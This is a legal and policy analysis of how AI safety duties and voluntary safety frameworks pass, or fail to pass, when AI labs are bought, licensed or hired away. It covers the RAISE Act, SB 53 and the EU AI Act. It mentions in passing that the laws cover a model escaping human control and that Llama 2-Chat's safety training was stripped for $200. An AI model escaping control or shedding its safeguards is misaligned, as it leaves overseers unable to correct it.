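Nvidia's online catalogue also offers a trial service for a smaller Laguna model. On its page, *Laguna XS 2.1*, Nvidia states that the model is "not owned or developed by NVIDIA". The page predates the deal, but the statement is still accurate because Nvidia licensed Model Factory without buying Poolside. On Buytaert's principle, however, Nvidia is responsible for the trial service because it runs the servers. If one of its new engineers recognised a fault, Nvidia could fix or withdraw its own copy that day, but the published terms would not oblige it to help Poolside correct the version on Hugging Face.

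Nvidia had made similar deals before. According to Dina, it paid about $900 million in a deal with Enfabrica, a hardware start-up, and $20 billion in one with the chip company Groq, whose top engineers it hired in December 2025. Groq then appointed new leaders, raised $650 million and reached a valuation of $3.5 billion by August. A company can therefore recover from such a deal, but Groq sells computing, so its recovery is weak evidence that a model developer could replace the people who know its models.

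### Microsoft and Inflection

Microsoft made an earlier deal of this kind in March 2024 with Inflection AI, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi. It hired almost the whole team, including two of the three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. The price may have been as high as $650 million, according to Thurrott's *UK CMA OKs Microsoft’s Hiring of Inflection Team*.

The terms of Microsoft's deal with Inflection are unusually well documented because the Competition and Markets Authority (2024) set them out in its decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*. Microsoft took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property and increased an existing line of credit to the company. Inflection and its shareholders agreed, for a payment, to give up any claims against Microsoft over the hiring. Microsoft also agreed to assign a team of the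 people it had hired to give Inflection engineering and technical support for a transition period. The published decision omits the length of that period.

The authority had to decide whether the deal was a merger. The test in British law is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, and an enterprise is a set of business activities, which need not be a whole company. The authority reasoned that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless people keep developing it, so the development team is the core of a business that makes models or chatbots. It concluded that acquiring such a team might count as a merger even without any other assets. Microsoft had also gained access to Inflection's intellectual property, which let the team continue its old plans at its new employer. The Independent's *Competition watchdog clears Microsoft arrangements with Inflection AI* quotes Joel Bamford,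 the authority's head of mergers, as saying the deal "does qualify as a merger under UK law".

The authority cleared the deal in September 2024 without a longer investigation. Pi had a very small share of chatbot use in Britain, and its competitors did not see it as a serious rival.

This finding did not make Microsoft responsible for Pi. The authority defined the acquired business as the hired team and the assets that came with it, and treated what remained of Inflection as a third party. The decision therefore supports both sides of the argument about responsibility, because it recognises that most of what made Inflection an AI developer went to Microsoft but leaves Inflection as a separate company with its own product.

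Suleyman still runs Microsoft AI and recently wrote its draft code of conduct for keeping advanced models under human control, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind's 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). The code is for Microsoft's own models, and Pi stayed with Inflection.

### Google and Character.AI

Character.AI runs an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on conversational AI at Google before starting the company. In August 2024 Google took a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language-model technology and hired both founders and some of the research team. The Wall Street Journal put the price at about $2.7 billion. Most of the staff stayed with Character.AI, which continued to run the app.

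Two months later Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with one of the app's characters. Garcia's lawyers argued that the company had few, if any, means of protecting him or alerting an adult, according to *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026).

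Some reports, including Newser's *Google to Settle Suit Alleging Chatbot Pushed Teen to Suicide*, which drew on the Associated Press, said the families sued Google because of its ties to the start-up after it hired the founders in the 2024 deal. But Sewell died six months before that deal, so Garcia needed grounds for suing Google that predated it.

In her product-liability claim, Garcia argued that Google had supplied a component of the app. American law can hold a component's maker responsible for a defective product if it was substantially involved in building the component into the product and this caused the defect. Garcia alleged that the technology behind the app originated at Google and that Google helped to integrate it. She also accused Google of aiding and abetting the start-up's wrongdoing by giving it substantial help, including cloud computing, while knowing of the danger. Google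 replied that the two companies were entirely separate and that it had not created, designed or managed any part of the app.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let both theories go forward, in the same ruling that allowed claims about the app's design. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim, so the ruling did not establish that Google had done any of this.

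No court decided the question. A January 7, 2026 filing showed that Garcia had reached a settlement with Character.AI, both founders and Google, Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases, and the filings did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

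The legal theories that survived against Google in 2025 concerned its alleged part in making and supporting the app before the boy's death, and Garcia could have relied on them even if Google had never made the 2024 deal. A licensee with no such history would be much harder to sue. The case is therefore weaker evidence than some take it to be that a licence-and-hire deal will not protect the larger company. Nvidia was already an investor in Poolside and a supplier of its chips, but neither role comes close to what Garcia alleged against Google.

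After the deal, Character.AI still made the safety decisions about its app. Although it had lost its founders, in late 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It could make this large change because it controlled a hosted service, and because restricting a chat feature by age takes much less specialist knowledge than retraining a model.

### Should the licensee answer for the old models?

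Critics can argue that these deals separate an AI company's value from its obligations. The larger company gets the team, which the British authority called the core of the business, and the investors get the money. Users and anyone the models harm must deal with a company that has lost much of its expertise and may have kept little of the fee. In a merger, the surviving company would have taken on every claim, but nobody outside the deal had a say in how it was structured.

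The argument against holding the licensee responsible is that it never released the earlier models. It did not decide that they were safe enough, earned no money from them and cannot switch them off. The company that did release them still exists, and people can sue it. Staff also change jobs all the time, and people don't normally hold an engineer's new employer liable for bridges the engineer designed at the old one. Poolside's difficulties suggest that a start-up that cannot afford to compete may lose its engineers even without a deal, and would then have neither a licence fee nor new investment.

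The reply seems right about liability for the original release. Making responsibility follow the engineers would also give strange results, since engineers keep changing employers. Shazeer announced in June 2026 that he was leaving Google for OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Nobel-winning AI scientist John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind*. If responsibility followed him, OpenAI would now bear some responsibility for Character.AI's early models, which it had nothing to do with.

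The reply is weaker on what happens after the deal. A company can plan for one engineer's resignation. But a firm that offers jobs to 109 people from a technical staff of fewer than 115 knows that the start-up may be unable to maintain its models, and the two parties can address this in the contract. The licensee could lend engineers back for a fixed period, as Microsoft agreed to do for Inflection. The start-up could keep part of the fee for support and legal claims, keep its own copy of the safety tests, and name someone to receive reports of faults. These terms would cost little next to a fee of $6 billion, and they would leave liability for the original release with the start-up.

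Merger review is a poor way to secure protections for users, even where a regulator finds that it has the power to review the deal. The British authority asked whether Microsoft's deal would harm competition, and cleared it largely because Pi was a weak competitor. That test did not cover how well anyone would look after Pi's users.

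## Who counts as the developer under AI safety laws after a transfer

New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require companies to assess the risks of their most capable models, publish information about them and report serious incidents. The two American laws place these duties on a "frontier developer", a company that has trained a very large model. The EU law places them on a "provider", a company that develops a model, or has one developed for it, and puts it on the market. A company that buys a finished model may have done none of this. New York's legislature passed a rule for that situation in 2025 and repealed it the next year, before it had ever applied.

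The American laws cover much rarer harms than product liability does. They center on catastrophic risk, the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The child's medicine dose in the earlier example and Grok's sexual images both fall far outside this definition.

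### New York's lost transfer clause

The 2025 version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act put its duties on "large developers". The bill as introduced, the New York State Legislature's *A. 6453*, defined these as companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. Under the same definition, if a person transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, then "the receiving person shall be considered the large developer" and would take on the Act's duties from then on. This provision was still in the bill when it passed, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*.

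Under this clause, if Fennick had sold all its rights in a frontier model to Halden, Halden would have become the large developer without having trained anything. The bill as introduced would also have required a large developer to keep its test results for as long as the model was in use plus five years, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. That would have given a buyer a reason to ask for the test records, but the duty to warn in American product-liability law gives it some reason not to.

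The parties could have avoided the clause, and left the duties with the seller, by adding a line to the contract. A seller that kept any right, such as permission to use the model in its own research, would have remained the large developer, and the buyer would not have become one. A licence-and-hire deal would not have triggered the clause, because the start-up keeps its rights.

Lawyers also had reason to doubt that the clause covered ordinary sales. It came straight after an exemption for accredited colleges and universities doing academic research, so it looks like a way to close a loophole. Without it, a university could train a model under the exemption and sell it to a company that had trained nothing, and neither would be the large developer. Baker McKenzie described the clause under the heading "Carveout" and joined it to the university exemption with the word "However". A summary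 on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, described the exemption as covering academic research "not subsequently assigned to another party". A summary in the National Law Review also seems to treat transfers to companies as a limit on the exemption.

The wording, however, supports a broader reading that also covers sales by companies. The sentence about sales began "If a person", and the bill defined a person to include companies, partnerships and almost any other organisation. The sentence before it named colleges and universities, so the legislature could easily have named them again if it had wanted to cover only their sales. The same problem arises when a company sells its model, because the seller would still be the large developer of a model it could no longer monitor or withdraw. The broader reading is probably better, but no court will have to decide the question.

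Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature would pass separately. She signed those changes on March 27, 2026, and the amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the entire 2025 text and omits the transfer clause.

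*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by Morrison Foerster, explains that the amendment brought New York's law closer to California's. California's definitions never had a transfer clause. New York's university exemption remains, in a separate section that doesn't mention sales. If New York's transfer clause was meant only to stop universities from passing exempt models to companies, removing it reopened that loophole, though few universities can afford to train a model large enough for it to matter.

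The new Act also lacks a rule on corporate structure that was in the bill as introduced. The rule would have required courts to ignore the separation between affiliated companies if they had "purposely and unreasonably" arranged their structure to limit liability and that structure would have frustrated the recovery of penalties or damages. It could have mattered in a deal like SpaceX's purchase of xAI, where the buyer keeps the developer as a separate subsidiary.

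### What owners must tell New York

The 2026 Act requires companies to report who owns them. Under section 1428, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if "ownership of the frontier model is transferred" or the information in it changes materially. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, which gives the text that will apply from January, contains the same rule.

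The statement gives the developer's trading names, addresses and three contacts. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement also lists everyone who owns 5% or more of the developer or did so in the past five years. If the parent is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 50%. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contacts.

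This works well when somebody buys the whole company. The new parent's name belongs in the statement, so the purchase is a material change. A name change probably counts too. If the rule had applied in 2026, and assuming xAI met the size thresholds, it would have had to file again when SpaceX bought it, when it became SpaceXAI in July and when it became SpaceXSI in October.

The rule works less well when somebody buys only the model. The sale triggers a renewal of the developer's disclosure statement, but that statement describes the developer and its owners, and nothing on the statutory list requires the seller to name the buyer. A buyer that has never trained a frontier model is not a frontier developer, so it doesn't have to file. The penalty provision is also unclear. It applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a disclosure "as required by this section", but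 the Act doesn't define a large frontier model, and the section requires disclosures only from large frontier developers. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the more than $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large".

The office decides what information the statement must contain, so it could close part of this gap by requiring sellers to name the buyer. It could not use the form to make the buyer a developer.

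### Training as the test in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Under its definitions, as reproduced by the online legal library Counsel Stack, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of," such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it.

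New York's 2026 Act has the same definitions, so a transfer has much the same effect in both states. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, covers both laws. Both require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which both laws call a frontier AI framework. Only they face civil penalties for breaking these rules, which are up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

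Suppose Fennick trained Fennick Chat with 2 × 10^26 operations and had $80 million in revenue in 2026. Halden, which sells software to clinics and has never trained a frontier model, had $2 billion in revenue that year. Before any deal, Fennick must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but neither state's attorney general could seek these penalties if it didn't. If Halden buys Fennick, Fennick becomes its affiliate and their combined revenue is well over the limit. Fennick then needs a published safety framework and can face these penalties.

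Buying a whole company can therefore make the rules on its models stricter, though how soon is unclear. Suppose Halden buys Fennick in January 2027. On one reading of the definition, Halden's 2026 revenue counts at once because Halden is now an affiliate. On another, only revenue earned while the two were affiliates counts, so Fennick would not become a large developer until 2028. The first reading fits the plain wording better.

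The reverse can happen when a large group sells its AI lab. The group's revenue no longer counts toward the lab's total, so if the lab's own revenue is below $500 million, it no longer needs a safety framework, even though it offers the same models to the same customers.

If Halden buys only the weights and the rights to them, it is not a frontier developer under the definitions, because it has not trained a frontier model. Fennick "has trained" one, so it remains a frontier developer even after it has sold everything. But a frontier developer has to report incidents only if they concern "its frontier models", and Fennick could argue that Fennick Chat is no longer one of its models. Even if Fennick lost that argument, it might not know about an incident, because the logs that would reveal it are on Halden's servers. New York's Act also lets a large developer argue that someone else is responsible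 for a harm.

Retraining is harder to classify. Suppose Halden buys Fennick Chat and trains it further with 3 × 10^25 operations, 15% of what Fennick used. The new version's total exceeds 10^26, but a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power on the model, and Halden itself has used far less. Halden could argue that only its own training counts. A regulator could respond that the total includes the original run, whoever paid for it. But then anyone who slightly adjusted a very large open-weight model at home would also become a frontier developer, which the legislature can hardly have intended. Halden's reading is therefore more likely to prevail, and under it Halden becomes a frontier developer only if its own training passes 10^26 operations.

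If Halden does qualify, it needs a new transparency report only when it releases a "substantially modified" version. Neither definition section sets a threshold for substantial modification. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial, so they largely set the standard themselves.

### The provider in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover smaller models than the American laws do. The European Commission, which enforces these rules through its AI Office, presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The provider of such a model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk", and their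 providers must also test them, reduce those risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Fennick Chat is far above this threshold. We assume that Fennick Open, at 5 × 10^24 operations, is below it. Fennick Open is also too small for either American law to cover, whoever owns it.

Under the EU AI Act, a model's provider is whoever develops it or has it developed, and "places it on the market" under their own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. In one example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that uploads its own model to somebody else's repository is the provider, and the repository's owner is not. Buying a repository therefore does not make the new owner the provider of every model stored there. None of the guidelines'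 examples covers the sale of a model already on the market.

If Halden buys Fennick, Fennick is still the provider. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so Fennick must keep the documents and risk assessments up to date however often it retrains Fennick Chat for Halden.

If Halden buys only the weights and serves them unchanged, it has neither developed the model nor been the first to make it available in the EU. On a literal reading of the law, Fennick therefore remains the provider and must manage risks throughout the life of a model it no longer has. This reading is Halden's best argument. The strongest counterargument is the Commission's treatment of models from outside the EU. If a developer clearly rules out the use of its model in the EU, and another company builds it into a product and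 sells that product there anyway, the Commission regards the other company as the model's provider. Its stated aim is to ensure that all general-purpose models used in the EU comply. That aim would also support treating Halden as the provider, especially if Fennick has closed, but it would have to outweigh the word "first" in the law's text.

Under the Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk AI system already on the market, such as software that screens job applicants, becomes its provider. The Act has no matching rule for general-purpose models, so renaming Fennick Chat would not clearly make Halden its provider. The AI Office was still writing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain when CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) appeared in June. The new name could make Halden a manufacturer under the EU's product liability rules.

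### When retraining makes a buyer the provider

The AI Act does not specify who must comply when someone other than the provider modifies a model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The Commission treats the modifier as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

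For Fennick Chat, the EU threshold of one third is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. If Halden retrained the model with 8 × 10^25, it would be a provider in the EU but, on the more likely reading, not yet a frontier developer in California or New York. The reverse can happen with a larger model. If the original took 6 × 10^26 operations, the EU threshold would be 2 × 10^26, so a buyer that retrained it with 1.5 × 10^26 would be a frontier developer in California and New York but not a provider in the EU.

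If a buyer does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, a much lower limit applies. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That is a twentieth of the limit Halden would have if Fennick had told it the true figure. A buyer planning to retrain a model therefore has good reason to get the training records before it signs.

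A modifier that becomes the provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the new one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks and take on all the safety duties.

The Commission concedes that few modifications now reach the one-third threshold. It justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect the model's risks. But a cheap modification can still be dangerous, as the $200 removal of Llama 2-Chat's safety training showed. The Commission's guidelines could cover such cases, because the one-third test is only "indicative" and the deciding factor is a significant change in systemic risk. Under its *General FAQ*, which is less flexible, modifiers become providers "specifically when"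 they exceed a third. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law definitively.

It also matters whom the engineers are working for. Work on the provider's behalf belongs to the provider's own lifecycle, so if Halden lent engineers back to Fennick to repair Fennick Chat, as Microsoft agreed to do for Inflection, their changes would count as Fennick's. If the same engineers altered Halden's licensed copy for Halden, the one-third test would apply. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important sign of who made a modification.

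### Older models and the 2026 amendments

The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

Fennick Open is one of these older models, published by Fennick two years ago. If its licence is free and open, Fennick mainly needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. If Halden buys the assets in January 2027 and Fennick closes in the spring, the August deadline will pass with no provider left to meet it. Halden may hold the training records, but on the literal reading it has no duty to publish anything. A buyer that accepted the duty would not have to retrain the model to remove old data, but it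 would have to disclose and justify any gaps where information had been lost.

Halden could also lose the 2027 deadline by retraining a model such as Fennick Open beyond the one-third mark. The result would be Halden's own model, and the duties would apply as soon as Halden released it. Fennick can retrain Fennick Open and keep the 2027 deadline, because it is still the same model.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments appear to leave the provider rules and the 2027 deadline unchanged. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describe later dates for high-risk systems, new prohibitions, simpler paperwork for smaller companies and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026),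 a copy of the Act with the changes marked, shows that the law still applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the market. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, lists new dates for matters such as labels for AI-generated content and the high-risk rules.

According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the amendments clarify the AI Office's power to supervise an AI system when the same provider develops both the system and its underlying model. If Fennick sells a model but keeps the app built on it, the two may end up with different providers, and supervision of the app could then move to national authorities, which know less about the model.

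### Four buyers of Fennick Chat

The table shows how the three laws apply to four deals between Fennick and Halden, given the figures above and assuming Halden has never trained a frontier model itself.

| What Halden does | New York, from January 2027 | California | European Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the company | Fennick keeps the role and becomes a large developer. It must file a disclosure statement naming Halden | Same, without the filing | Fennick is still the provider, even after retraining | Small: unclear whether Halden's 2026 revenue counts at once |
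| Buys the weights and serves them unchanged | Halden has no role. Fennick keeps its role but is too small to have to report the sale | Same | Fennick probably remains the provider | Wide: the company running the model may have no duties, and the company with the duties cannot see how people use it |
| Buys the weights and retrains them | Halden is a developer if its own training passes 10^26 operations, and probably not below that | Same | Halden is a provider above about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, or lower if the change is significant | Wide: removing the safeguards can cost far less than any of these amounts |
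| Licenses the technology and hires the staff | Fennick keeps the role. Halden has duties only for models it trains | Same | Fennick is still the provider | Wide: Fennick has the duties but may lack the staff to meet them |

In the licence-and-hire deal, Halden's revenue does not count towards Fennick's, because a licence does not give Halden control of Fennick. But the licence fee might count, because neither state's definition excludes it from gross revenue. If Halden paid $600 million in 2027 and all of it counted as that year's revenue, Fennick would become a large frontier developer in 2028, with five engineers left. It would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, and could face penalties if it did not. None of the three laws would require Halden, which hired the other 40 engineers, to help.

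California gives those 40 engineers a little protection. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from using contracts to stop employees who work on catastrophic risks from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general. An engineer who signed such a contract at Fennick could argue that it does not stop them from reporting after they move to Halden, though the law protects employees and may not cover people who have left. The law would not protect an engineer who reported the medicine-dose fault, which is not a catastrophic risk.

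The results change if the buyer already trains frontier models, because it is then a frontier developer before the deal. Its safety framework has to cover its own frontier models, which most naturally includes one it has bought, and it would also have to report incidents involving that model. If it serves the bought model unchanged, it could still argue that no transparency report is required, because the model is neither new nor substantially modified. In the EU, training other models does not determine whether the buyer is the provider of the one it bought.

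The problem is limited for now because most companies that can afford a frontier lab, or want one, already train large models. But a hospital group, a cloud-hosting company or an investor that buys a failed lab's models cheaply could well be in Halden's position, and such a buyer is less likely to have its own safety staff.

Bringing back New York's 2025 clause would transfer the duties to a buyer of all the rights, but a seller could block that by keeping a minor licence, or escape its own duties by selling to a shell company with no money or staff. A better rule would follow Buytaert's principle and give the duties to whoever can change the model and withdraw it from use, and require the seller to hand over its test records. It would need to exempt cloud companies that only run a model for its owner. Without such a rule, Fennick's sale contract can require Halden to monitor Fennick Chat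 and report incidents, but ordinarily only Fennick could enforce that promise, and it could not do so if it had shut down.

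## Whether a lab's safety promises bind its new owner

Labs promise more than the law requires. They publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. They also sign pledges at summits and at the White House. A lab's new owner can drop any promise that nobody else can enforce. The table groups promises by what keeps them in force.

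| What holds the promise in place | Example | Who can enforce it | After a change of owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own policy | A safety framework, where no law requires one | Nobody | The owner can rewrite or delete it |
| The law against deception | A claim on Fennick's website that it tests every update | Consumer-protection agencies, and customers in some states | Binds any owner that keeps making the claim |
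| A contract | A clause giving a business customer 30 days' notice of changes | The customer | Passes with the whole company. In an asset sale, passes only if the buyer takes over the contract |
| A regulator's condition | OpenAI's 2025 commitments to two state attorneys general | The regulator | Depends on the wording, and on whether the regulator learns of the deal |
| An order that names successors | The US Federal Trade Commission's 2022 order against Twitter | The regulator, through the courts | Binds the successor until the order expires or the regulator lifts it |

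### Safety frameworks and changes of owner

Companies expect to change their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia, and all twelve include provisions for updates. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists nine elements that most of the frameworks share, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting a release, but a change of owner is not one of them.

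An individual framework could still cover a change of owner, but there is little sign of this in recent ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a chapter on how the company changes the framework but none on a change of owner. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft says it expects the document to be "revised significantly over time". xAI's current framework contains nothing about mergers or acquired models, although it took effect five months after SpaceX bought the company. It lists events that may prompt a new evaluation, including a serious incident, a model update and a riskier use of the model in xAI's own systems. The list doesn't include buying a model from another lab, even though the model's test records may be missing, which would be a good reason to run the tests again.

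California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their own safety frameworks and, if they make a material change to one, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Someone who buys a whole lab can therefore weaken its framework, but only publicly. A buyer of the model's weights alone may not need a framework.

### xAI's framework before and after the merger

xAI's framework had already changed twice before SpaceX arrived. The first draft, which xAI (2025) published in February, applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it left out every version of Grok that people were using. xAI planned to update it within three months and took six. The version that xAI (2025) issued in August covered "AI models such as Grok". On December 30, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) issued another, which it said complied with the new law.

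The December text set two undemanding numerical limits for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the forbidden questions in a set about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The August version already included the MASK limit, and AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the test has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe.

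The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30 has neither limit. xAI LLC, the company that makes Grok, published it, and the text does not mention SpaceX. The framework also no longer includes the names of the benchmarks, the reference to California's law or the passages on whistleblowers. Instead, xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, monitoring after release, and a way for downstream users to report problems. It also added harmful manipulation to the risks it assesses.

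The new text is firmer on one point. The old one allowed that a model's benefits might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified, whereas xAI now promises to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. But outsiders can no longer check that judgement. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) still reports results on some of the old biology tests and on a version of MASK, though there is no longer a pass mark to compare them with.

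The evidence that the new owner is to blame for this is weak. The June text takes its risk categories from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the European Commission was about to gain the power to fine providers. Other labs were rewriting their frameworks as well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published fuller versions as the American and European deadlines approached, though these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. Musk also controlled xAI both before and after the merger, so the case is little guide to what an unrelated buyer would have done.

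xAI's record on safety reports looks much the same on either side of the merger. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it had joined other labs in promising to be open about its risk assessments, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) noted. A year later, under SpaceX, it launched Grok 4.5 without a model card, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. The card it then published carries a date five days after the launch.

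The framework does not make clear whether it covers earlier Grok models. It applies to "frontier AI models, such as Grok", before and after release, and does not name a version. The natural reading includes an older Grok that xAI still hosts, at least while xAI regards it as a frontier model, but the framework does not define when a model stops being one. Its emergency measures, closing users' accounts and shutting the system down, would not affect copies of Grok-1, whose weights xAI published in 2024.

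### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Musk and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of control: internal checks on what their models can do and how they behave, a team that makes sure those checks work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

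Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists Musk as signing for xAI, but by December the White House was counting SpaceX among the signatories. The difference matters most for the fourth layer, because SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June, is the company whose board answers to outside shareholders. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), SpaceX and the other five companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet by the same date.

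President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not set a common auditor or a single testing method. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still decide how far their own oversight extends. For instance, SpaceX could ask its auditor to look only at the newest Grok.

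The accord would not clearly cover a later buyer either. Its text, much of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), refers to companies "training and deploying frontier models". Halden trains no models, so it would fall outside the accord even after buying a signatory's best model.

Earlier pledges give some idea of how well such promises last. In 2023 the Biden White House collected voluntary safety commitments from AI companies. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments, and only some said yes (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Inflection AI said it would, though by then most of the people who had made its promise worked at Microsoft. Microsoft, which had also signed, declined to comment.

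### Promises as evidence in court

A new owner that quietly breaks a voluntary safety promise can still face legal trouble. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that rule nationally. Suppose Fennick's website claims that it tests every update of Fennick Chat for dangerous medical advice. Halden buys the company, leaves the page up and stops the tests. Halden is deceiving customers itself, so nobody has to show that it inherited Fennick's obligations. If it takes the page down and tells customers why, it can generally stop testing.

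The law against deception punishes false claims about testing but doesn't require anyone to keep testing. According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. Baker Botts reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opened an investigation in autumn 2026 into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies.

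Abandoned promises could matter in negligence cases too. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that voluntary AI standards already carry weight in American courts, because judges ask what precautions were reasonable, not only what was customary. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not carrying a radio receiver, although most tugs had none. By the same reasoning, someone injured by Fennick Chat could cite the test that Halden dropped to show that the precaution was practical and affordable. Halden could answer that the test never caught anything.

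### OpenAI's conditions

When OpenAI changed its corporate form in October 2025, it needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. They could have sued to stop the change because a non-profit controlled OpenAI and attorneys general supervise charities' assets. Delaware's Kathy Jennings set out her terms in a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta made an agreement with the company.

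OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the directors. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. OpenAI must also tell Delaware in advance about significant changes to its governance.

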